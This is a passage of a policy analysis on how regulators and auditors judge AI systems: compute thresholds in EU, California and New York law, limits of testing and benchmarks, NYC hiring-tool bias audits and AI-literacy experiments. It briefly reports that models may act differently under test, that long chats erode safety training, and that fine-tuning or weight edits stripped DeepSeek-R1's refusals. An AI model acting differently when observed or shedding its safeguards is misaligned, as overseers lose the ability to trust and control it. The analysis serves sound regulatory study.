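California and New York have set a higher threshold. California's SB 53 covers broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The National Law Review gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same figure. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. The 70-billion-weight model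 would need about 16 times as much training compute to reach the two states' threshold.

| Law | Training compute | Main consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^23 operations | If the model generates language, images or video, the Commission normally treats it as general-purpose, and the developer must document it and summarise its training data |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
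| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Duties on transparency and the management of catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents, with further duties if its revenue exceeds $500 million |

### What the count leaves out

Training compute became a popular measure because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that this link has weakened. One reason is that newer models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, can use extra computation to reason before they answer. A model with 70 billion weights uses roughly 1.4 × 10^14 operations to generate 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to generate 100,000. A customer who pays for the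 longer reasoning may get a much better answer from a model whose training compute has not changed.

Tools have a similar effect. Lin cites PaperQA2, which combines a language model with software that finds and reads whole research papers. It answered questions about the scientific literature with 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for experts with PhD-level knowledge, full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. A company can add such software long after training.

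Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation, so the models below a fixed computation threshold become more capable over time. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data with the large model, but not the computation used to train the large model. The small model can therefore stay below the threshold even if it learns abilities that took a lot of computation to develop in the large model.

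The compute threshold can also catch too many models. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, because it dated from 2023. As more developers can afford that much computation, passing the threshold becomes weaker evidence that a model is among the most advanced.

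### A cheap first filter

The people who write these rules often know that compute is a crude measure. In its guidelines, the Commission called it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and said its approach might change. It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily, and because it thought it was not feasible to list precisely the abilities that make a model general-purpose. California's legislators acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the leading ones, might one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and require further legislation.

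*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended compute as a way to choose which models deserve further scrutiny. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and Erben and colleagues point out that companies renting out computers could help verify it without seeing trade secrets. A compute threshold also tends to spare small firms, because training above it is expensive.

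European law treats the 10^25 line as a presumption that can be wrong in both directions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not belong among them. The Commission can also change the figure. Someone who knew all the line's flaws could therefore still want one like it.

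The think tank CERRE (2025) objects more broadly that a single number tied to one method of building AI departs significantly from technologically neutral law. The AI Act originally regulated systems according to their use, and legislators added the thresholds for models after ChatGPT appeared. A rule based on use would remain relevant if developers changed their methods, but it would apply only once somebody had found a use for the model. A compute threshold applies earlier, which matters most if the developer plans to let anyone download the weights.

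### What a test before release can show

Testing examines what a model does, so it seems to avoid the problems of using compute to estimate risk. If a tester gets a model to produce working instructions for a cyberattack, the developer learns that it has that ability. The developer learns less from a failed attempt, since another prompt or an extra tool might have worked.

Even a large test can miss rare failures. Suppose testers send a chatbot 1,000 typical requests and receive no dangerous replies. The true rate could still be 0.3%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of getting 1,000 safe replies in a row:

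0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05

At that rate, a product that answered ten million such requests a day would give about 30,000 dangerous replies. People who deliberately misuse a chatbot do not send typical requests, so they may get dangerous replies more often.

A test result applies only to the system the testers used. Lin recommends that they record its prompts, tools, stored data and settings, and check whether the result holds when these change. Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

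An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that even well-run tests of models cannot prevent harm alone, because harm also depends on the people and organisations that use them. Long conversations, for instance, can weaken a chatbot's safety training in ways its developer did not anticipate. The essay compares this with the car industry, where manufacturers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even if the contract forbids it. It recommends that organisations assess each use of AI, as guidance to US federal agencies already requires. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes would then check the summaries, even if the developer had already tested the model.

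Supporters of testing models reply that fixing a fault in the model can protect everyone who later builds on it. This is a good reason to test before release, particularly if the developer will publish the weights and cannot recall them, but not to stop testing afterwards.

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Without that information,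 outsiders can hardly judge what officials expect to learn from a month of access. Officials could find some dangerous abilities in that time, but they could not observe how the public would use the model.

### Benchmark scores and broader claims

Developers often summarise a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, warns that companies test models on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about abilities such as reasoning. Its main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%.

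Someone might base three claims on a high GPQA score. The score gives good support to the first, that the model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The second, that it can answer specialised scientific questions in general, needs more evidence, including results from open-ended questions and from subjects such as medicine and engineering. The third is that the model has general reasoning ability. It may well have this ability, but GPQA alone gives little support for the claim, which would also need results from other kinds of reasoning, such as logical puzzles, and a comparison with established tests.

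Safety benchmarks have the same problem. A model's score on factual questions about viruses is not enough to show how much it would help someone trying to make a virus in a laboratory. A regulator who misread the score could approve a dangerous system or restrict a safe one.

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that before a system is used in a critical field such as healthcare, its developers state which claims their tests support and why. An official could then compare the claims with the tests without knowing how the model works. This would be a modest safeguard, because the developers would still choose the tests.

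The AI Act allows the Commission to use benchmarks to classify risk, but when the Commission issued its guidelines in 2025, the automatic triggers all depended on compute. So Salaudeen and colleagues are overstating when they also say that the Act already classifies risk by benchmark performance. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying the most advanced models by condensing the results of many benchmarks into a few numbers. This could catch a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. But a combined score would inherit the weaknesses of its benchmarks and would describe only the systems that someone had tested.

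### The neutral core and rules on modified models

One of the six misconceptions Lin identifies is that safety training is a removable filter over a neutral core. Even so, people can often undo much of that training. Independent groups have trained DeepSeek-R1 further to reduce its censorship, and have also identified the weights most associated with the censorship and edited or removed them. The altered models largely kept their other abilities. Testing the original model would therefore have given little information about how the altered versions would respond to the same questions.

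Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, this means further training on more than 5 trillion tokens. Someone who trained it on 100 million tokens of answers to dangerous questions would use one fifty-thousandth of that amount and might still remove many of its refusals.

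The Commission reasoned that a modification above the line would probably change a model significantly, but smaller modifications may also change its risks. For models that pose systemic risk, the Commission added that the original developer could not reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification, which suggests that the developer should plan for smaller ones. But the 70-billion-weight model is below the 10^25 line, so its developer would not normally have to assess systemic risks.

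New York, by contrast, requires developers of the largest models to publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" version. Those with revenue above $500 million must also explain how they decide what counts as substantial. This rule can cover a small change with serious effects, but it gives developers a lot of discretion. Regulators could instead compare how a model behaves before and after modification, and the Joint Research Centre's collection includes a framework for doing this.

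The Commission does treat capability and safety measures as separate in one respect. A developer cannot avoid the systemic-risk category by arguing that its safeguards make a highly capable model harmless. This rule makes sense even if safety training changes the weights, because safeguards can fail and other people can undo them, so it need not reflect a belief in a neutral core.

The belief could do more damage in a rule on political neutrality. Suppose a government decided to buy only neutral chatbots, and its officials assumed that a model was neutral until its developer gave it values. They might ask suppliers to remove the later training that gives the model those values. The model would still reflect the texts its developer had collected and the opinions common in them. Officials would do better to define neutrality, for instance as describing the main positions on a disputed question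 fairly, and test the finished product against that definition. They would still have to decide which positions to include, and knowledge of machine learning would not help them with that.

There is little evidence that policymakers hold this belief. Lin looked for it in the AI policies of several scientific publishers and associations and found little about this kind of training.

### Ignorance or choice

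The official documents mostly contradict the idea that a model's risk is fixed. The Commission expects developers of the riskiest models to assess them continuously, before and after release, and expects the standard for "most advanced" to change as capabilities grow. New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, which would be unnecessary if a test before release could fully establish a model's risk.

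The one-third rule depends on this belief more than the other rules do, because it is a good guide to risk only if modifications that use little computation seldom make a model more dangerous. The Commission did not make that claim. It acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the criterion, called the rule "primarily forward-looking", and defended the high threshold as a way to let most developers innovate without excessive regulation. It may have understood that the rule could miss some dangerous modifications and accepted this.

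New York legislators clearly knew about one of the gaps. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the bill they passed in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its own computation cost more than $5 million. The governor then negotiated changes, and the amended definition of a frontier model no longer mentions distillation. Negotiators may have wanted to match California's law or reduce the burden on companies.

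Interests have also affected the debate over the EU's threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, so a higher threshold would not necessarily be a concession to industry. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, though its officials were almost certainly aware of the criticism.

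It is too early to say that any of these rules has failed because of a mistaken belief. New York's has not taken effect. The Commission gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers allow it to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that summer. If the Commission missed a dangerous model below the threshold, the threshold would be part of the cause, but the size of the unit might be too, because the Commission can designate such a model only if someone notices it.

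## What auditors look for and what they miss

Few regulators have the staff to examine every AI system themselves, so some laws make companies hire an outside auditor. Many of these audits look for bias, and what an auditor finds depends partly on where they expect bias to come from. Some people believe that bias comes from faulty data, or from a single input such as gender, and that a company can remove it by cleaning the data or deleting the input.

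### Deleting gender

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, all equally able to do it. The employer has removed gender from its data, but its hiring model rejects anyone with a gap in their career. Ten men and 50 women have one, so the model selects 90 men and 50 women.

A model that screens applicants can reject women five times as often as men, even if every record is accurate and it never receives anyone's gender, because it penalizes career gaps, which are more common among the women. An auditor who expected the bias to come from a gender input might change "man" to "woman" on a few application forms and run them again. The results would stay the same, and the auditor might conclude that the model was fair, although counting the men and women it selects would reveal the problem.

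The belief is partly right, because unrepresentative data do cause bias and leaving out a characteristic sometimes helps. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, professionals who used a model that did not use gender or nationality showed no preference between men and women. But removing a characteristic works less well if the remaining inputs are closely related to it.

Deleting data on gender can also hide bias, because an auditor who does not know which applicants are women cannot compare them with the men. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts about a New York City law on hiring software. One described clients who did not collect data on ethnicity or gender "because it's sensitive" and then claimed that bias was impossible. (A member of the European Parliament made a similar assumption when he asked whether objective data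 could lead to a discriminatory decision.) Another client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

### Error-free data in the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required the data behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Nobody could guarantee this for millions of records. Many labels, such as "good employee", are also judgements that can't be checked against a correct answer. Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act* quotes a later draft that required data to be "appropriately vetted for errors". The final text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible".

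The wording does not show who asked for the change. Engineers had reason to call the original demand impossible, and companies had reason to want a lighter duty, so the change could reflect better understanding, successful lobbying or both.

The final Act still connects good data with fairness. Its introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, describes high-quality data as vital for a system to work as intended and not "become a source of discrimination". That is true of many systems, but the one in the career-gap example could discriminate even if its data were accurate, complete and representative.

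Besides errors, Article 10 requires suppliers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If the hiring model rejects everyone with a career gap, for example, the employer never learns how well those people would have done, and the next model will have almost no evidence that they can do the job. The drafters anticipated this feedback loop, so they understood that bias can involve more than incorrect entries in a table.

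### What New York requires

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The law covers employers and employment agencies that use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have examined the software within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

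For software that selects candidates, the auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the career-gap example, the ratio for women is 50% ÷ 90% = 0.56. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. An employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a higher one does not prove that its hiring is lawful.

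The impact ratio would therefore expose the career-gap model, even though gender is not among its inputs, but it would not reveal the cause. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit has to cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability. A model that penalised career gaps might also reject many people who had been ill, and a New York auditor would not have to check for this.

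### Who decides whether a tool is covered

A tool falls under the law only if a computer at least partly determined its inputs and their relative importance. The law could cover a model that learned from past hiring to reject people with career gaps, but it would not cover a tool in which a manager typed the same rule, even though both would reject the same women. An ordinary linear regression also meets the definition if a computer derived its weights from records of past applicants, so Groves and colleagues go too far when they say the definition narrows the law to deep learning (large neural networks).

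The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, a tool meets this condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose one employer bases its decisions 40% on the tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on references. A second employer gives the same score 40% and the interview 60%. The law covers only the first, although the score has the same weight in both.

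Only the employer knows how it weighs these things, so in practice the employer decides whether the law applies. Applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

Groves and colleagues read 46 public comments on the rules from January 2023. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and it stayed. DCWP could hardly have deleted words in the statute, but it could have interpreted them more broadly. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

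### How a good ratio can hide bias

Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. In this example, each employer has 100 applicants of each sex.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 (women) |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.4 (men) |
| A and B combined | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

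Employer A could publish the ratio of 1.0, even though a woman who applies there is half as likely as a man to be selected. The rules allow this if the employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. DCWP does not require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs.

Pooling can also create a false alarm. Suppose employer C has 100 male and 20 female applicants and selects 60% of each group, while employer D has 20 male and 100 female applicants and selects 20% of each. Combined, they select 64 of 120 men and 32 of 120 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5, even though each employer selects both sexes at the same rate. The case for pooling is that a small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable ratio, but an auditor could pool the data and still publish each employer's figures beside the combined ones.

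If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is 1.0. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men, an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) used invented examples and real recruitment data in *Local Law 144* to show that this measure can underestimate bias, and criticised an earlier version based on average scores for the same reason. They worked for Holistic AI, which became one of the busiest auditors under the law. Their paper appeared about two months before the city adopted its final rules, which kept the median.

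Small groups cause the opposite problem. One of DCWP's worked examples includes groups of only four people, so one person changes a group's rate by 25 percentage points. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these groups are slightly above that limit.

### The audits employers published

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data, which an auditor may use when there are too few real records. Some test data consisted of scores from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group on average, so the impact ratio should be close to 1.0 regardless of how the real tool behaves.

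Most audits (83%) lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and a few lacked it for far more applicants than they included. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.90 times the men's, and another 50 applicants have not stated their sex. If all 50 are women whom the tool rejected, the women's true rate is 45 ÷ 150 = 30%, or 0.60 times the men's. If all 50 are women whom it selected, the women's rate is 95 ÷ 150 = 63%, which is higher than the men's 50%.

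Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits that gave the necessary figures. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the same group, which is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these people resembled the other applicants in race and sex, the figure fell to 28%.

Even as reported, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. All of these involved race or a combination of race and sex, and none involved sex alone. An earlier study of 13 reports had found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible, because each audit contains many ratios. The tables in DCWP's example have 23. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, then about 61% of audits would contain at least one that did:

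1 − 0.96^23 ≈ 0.61

Real ratios are not independent, but the calculation shows that one low figure in a long table is weak evidence against a tool, particularly if it concerns a small group.

Some companies drew much stronger conclusions from their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for most applicants. These statements may reflect a belief that an impact ratio measures every kind of bias, or they may just be marketing.

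### Missing audits and weak enforcement

Most employers in Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) published neither an audit nor a notice. For the study, 155 students searched 391 employers' websites and found audits from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Outsiders cannot tell how many of the others broke the law. If no audit can be found, the employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its software fell outside the law's definition. It might also have hidden the audit in an obscure part of its website or withheld an embarrassing result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the companies that comply but not those that don't.

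Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. At $1,500 a day, the fine for using one unaudited tool comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer that published a bad ratio would give lawyers evidence for such a suit. The published audits may therefore be more favourable than the unpublished ones.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

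DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. The article comes from DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits itself.

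Some of these problems require statistical knowledge to detect, but anyone can check whether a company has posted a document. DCWP did not use the workbook it had for such reviews or consult the city's technology office. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained or to look for violations beyond the complaints it received.

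According to Wright and colleagues, the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had that power and rarely used it.

### What auditors believe

No study appears to have tested auditors on how machine learning works, so the evidence about their assumptions comes from interviews and from what they publish. The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed generally understood the law's defects. One objected that the reference group is whichever group did best, which auditors learn only after seeing the data. Traditionally, analysts choose the groups to compare in advance. The highest of 14 small groups may have come first partly by luck, in which case the others look worse than they should.

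The same auditor pointed out that the rules gave almost no guidance on sampling, so a dishonest firm "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Others reported that some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although DCWP forbids it. An auditor may know that such guesses are unreliable and make them anyway because the client has no better data.

Auditors made some of the mistakes in the published audits themselves. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and people selected. They also found that 54% of audits contained an impact ratio above 1.0, which the legal definition rules out because no group can be selected at a higher rate than the most selected one. Most of these ratios arose because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the reference. That disagreement came from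 misreading the rule, or perhaps from trying to avoid using a tiny group as the reference, and has little to do with how the software works.

Some auditors have argued in print for doing more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) draws on its authors' work as auditors and supplements the required statistics with a review of how a company governs its software and an assessment of risks. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists the limited range of groups, the impact ratio and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. Both papers come from people who sell audits and would gain from demand for more thorough ones, but independent researchers have made many of the same criticisms.

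Clients seldom pay for this extra work. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the groups the law lists. Many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed worked for companies they already knew, and two said advising companies paid better than auditing them. Two interviewees thought payment might threaten an auditor's independence. American law prohibits financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. New York bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, and some early audits were done by another department of the same employer.

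An audit designed around known harms is unlikely to discover new ones. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits concentrate on high-stakes uses such as hiring and child protection, and that established methods look for numerical gaps between groups. Lawmakers have good reasons to begin with those uses. But even in hiring, an audit that looks only for numerical gaps would pass an assistant that selected men and women at the same rate while writing condescending notes about the women.

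### Audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor has to determine whether the company is meeting its obligations under the Act (*Addressing the regulatory gap*, 2024). The three possible verdicts are "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative" (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). Unless the verdict is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific improvements and a timetable for them.

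Draft rules for these audits asked auditors to consider the risks that a service breaks the law, that the company's own checks fail to detect it, and that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors use the same scheme, and they have long experience of how companies' accounts go wrong. The first platform auditors, who wrote their reports in 2024, had no comparable experience of how recommender systems go wrong.

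Large accounting firms did much of this work. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. *Beyond the Checkbox* studied how auditors assessed algorithmic systems in four of the first reports, about 180 pages in all. These four reports are a small part of the first round. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) lists others on services such as YouTube, Snapchat and Google Search.

The auditors define "main parameters" differently, which is the clearest sign of confusion in these reports, but the law's vagueness explains the differences at least as well as ignorance of recommender systems does. An auditor can read a platform's terms of service to confirm that they list some parameters, but has to test the system to find out whether those parameters have the most influence on the ranking. A positive verdict means much more after testing, so readers need to know which method the auditor used.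 The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, as New York's employers do.

### What access an audit needs

Each kind of access would tell an auditor something different about the career-gap model.

| What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|
| Records of who applied and whom the model selected, with their sex | The impact ratio for women is 0.56 |
| The model's response to invented applications | Adding a career gap leads to rejection |
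| The model's weights and training data | Whether the model learned the rule from the employer's past decisions |
| The whole hiring process | Whether recruiters correct the disparity or make it worse |

Invented applications are enough to find the cause here because the model uses one simple rule. If a language model read entire CVs, the auditor might not know which of thousands of details to vary, and examining the model's internal workings could narrow the search. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that companies let auditors run any test they like through a controlled connection, without giving them the model's weights. This would partly address the vendors' objection that audits expose trade secrets.

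New York's law does not specify how much access auditors must get, and it places duties only on employers, who usually rent the software from a vendor. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors withheld data and that confidentiality agreements hindered their work. One said getting vendors to cooperate was among the "biggest obstacles" to compliance. The city left vendors out mainly for legal reasons, since most are probably based outside its jurisdiction.

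The rules also leave open whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Suppose recruiters review everyone the career-gap model rejects and reinstate 5 men and 30 women. The whole process then selects 95 men and 80 women, a ratio of 0.84, while the ratio for the model alone is still 0.56. An employer could choose whichever figure looked better.

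More access would not settle every dispute. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists common obstacles for auditors, including restricted data, uncertainty about which measure of fairness to use, and disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor. The career-gap model selects every man and every woman without a gap, so an auditor who compared only applicants with similar careers would get a ratio of 1.0. Whether that comparison is fair depends on whether a career gap predicts how well a person can do the job. An auditor who understood the model perfectly could still get this wrong without knowing about the job.

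### Why the audits fell short

The belief that bias is a fault in the data probably did little harm to the AI Act. The 2021 wording is consistent with that belief, but legislators changed it before the Act became law. The final article requires suppliers to look for bias as well as errors. Like Article 14 on human oversight, this article does not apply yet.

New York's law seems to rest on a different belief, that publishing impact ratios will lead employers to choose fairer tools. Groves and colleagues and Wright and colleagues attribute this reasoning to the law, but they infer it largely from the law's design. Laurie Cumbo, the council member who sponsored the law, said she wanted to curb unjust hiring practices, but this motive doesn't show how she thought audits would work.

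Some of the rules depend on treating the impact ratio as a better measure than it is. Officials who recognised that pooling employers' data can hide bias would have had good reason to require each employer's own figures. The officials received two rounds of comments from employers, vendors, law firms and advocacy groups, and revised the rules after each round. They also said they had left the requirements for test data open to allow "flexibility and development of best practices".

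But better statistics would not have made the law work, because most employers never published an audit. They decided for themselves whether the law covered them, had a financial reason to keep bad results private, and faced an agency that seldom checked. Lobbying, the limits of the city's jurisdiction and scarce resources explain most of this. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for the failures in DCWP's review of the 32 companies, because its staff had the published audits and still missed most of the possible violations, though they could have asked the city's technology office for help.

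It may soon become clearer why few employers have published audits. By November 2026, DCWP had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and was paying particular attention to algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). If many more employers start publishing audits while the rules stay the same, weak enforcement was probably the main reason they hadn't before. Even with stronger enforcement, Employer A could comply by publishing a ratio of 1.0.

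## Experiments that tried to correct mistaken beliefs

Teaching might help officials who misread an audit or misunderstand a chatbot. Researchers have tried several kinds of teaching, mostly on the general public. A lesson can change what people know, how much they think they know, and what they do, but few experiments measure all three. Many rely on questionnaires in which people rate their own "AI literacy". Researchers often report these ratings as measures of knowledge, although they measure confidence.

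### Showing Facebook users their missing posts

In the 2015 interviews with Facebook users, Eslami and colleagues asked 40 people whether their News Feed left anything out, then tried to correct mistaken beliefs by showing them a program called FeedVis. One column listed everything the person's friends had recently posted, and another listed only the posts Facebook had selected for the feed. A second screen grouped friends by how many of their posts had appeared in the feed. Participants could then move friends and posts between groups to show what they would have preferred.

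After seeing the two columns, nobody could still believe that the feed was complete. Many were upset at first, especially if the missing posts came from relatives or close friends. But on average they moved only 17% of the posts, compared with 43% of the friends, and more than half came to appreciate the filter during the session. Many of the hidden posts were things like birthday messages between other people.

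Two to six months later, the researchers emailed the participants to ask whether they now used Facebook differently, and 30 replied. Eslami and colleagues report that 83% described a change, but they also mention nine people who described none, which would make the figure 70%. Thirteen people had used the feed's settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by date. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends, for example by thinking harder before liking a post. Six were less satisfied with the feed, and one woman had left Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

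This is weak evidence that the demonstration changed behaviour, because there was no comparison group and people described their own habits. The email also gave examples of changes, such as liking more posts or switching to the "Most Recent" setting, and these were among the changes people reported. People who already knew about the filter reported much the same changes as those who had just discovered it, so the discovery cannot fully explain them.

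FeedVis also revealed only that Facebook filtered posts, not how. After giving up the mistaken belief that posts were unfiltered, a few participants tried to spread their own posts further, for instance by liking them. The demonstration had not shown that this would work, and they had not tested it.

### Acting as a model in training

More recent experiments teach people how language models work. LLMimic is an online tutorial, about 15 minutes long, in which people play the part of a model in training. They go through the main stages of training by choosing the next token from a list, imitating example answers and picking the better of two acceptable replies. The screen shows them how well they are doing.

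In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the tutorial on 274 American adults. About half used it, and the rest watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then rated their own AI literacy on ten seven-point questions. The tutorial group averaged 55.2 out of 70 and the video group 51.4. The difference is statistically significant, but these ratings measure confidence, and spending a quarter of an hour acting as a language model could make people feel better informed whether or not they are.

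The experiment also measured behaviour. Each participant talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to extract money for no particular cause, or promoted certain hotels. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the tutorial group. If half the video group had given in, their odds would have been 1 to 1, and the tutorial group's odds would have been 0.58 to 1, which means that about 37% gave in:

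0.58 ÷ (1 + 0.58) ≈ 0.37

The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%. The participants also knew they would not lose real money.

Higher literacy scores did not explain the resistance, because people who rated their literacy highly were no harder to persuade than anyone else. The tutorial's content may be a better explanation, since it included examples of manipulation and had participants produce persuasive messages, which could have put them on their guard without improving their understanding of training. Tutorial participants were also less likely to give to the charity, so the tutorial may have made them warier of chatbots in general. Among those who did pay, the tutorial group offered more to the charity than the video group ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 compared with $61). This might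 reflect better judgement, but few people paid the chatbot with no cause.

### Simulations against plain text

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, tested knowledge as well as confidence. They assigned 605 American adults to one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity, or the assumptions built into datasets. Each topic had three groups of about 50 people. One group used an interactive web article, another read the same explanation as a plain document, and the third had no tutorial. Everyone answered multiple-choice questions about realistic cases before and after. In one case, modelled on an Amazon recruiting tool that had marked down women, participants chose which applicants such software would probably disadvantage.

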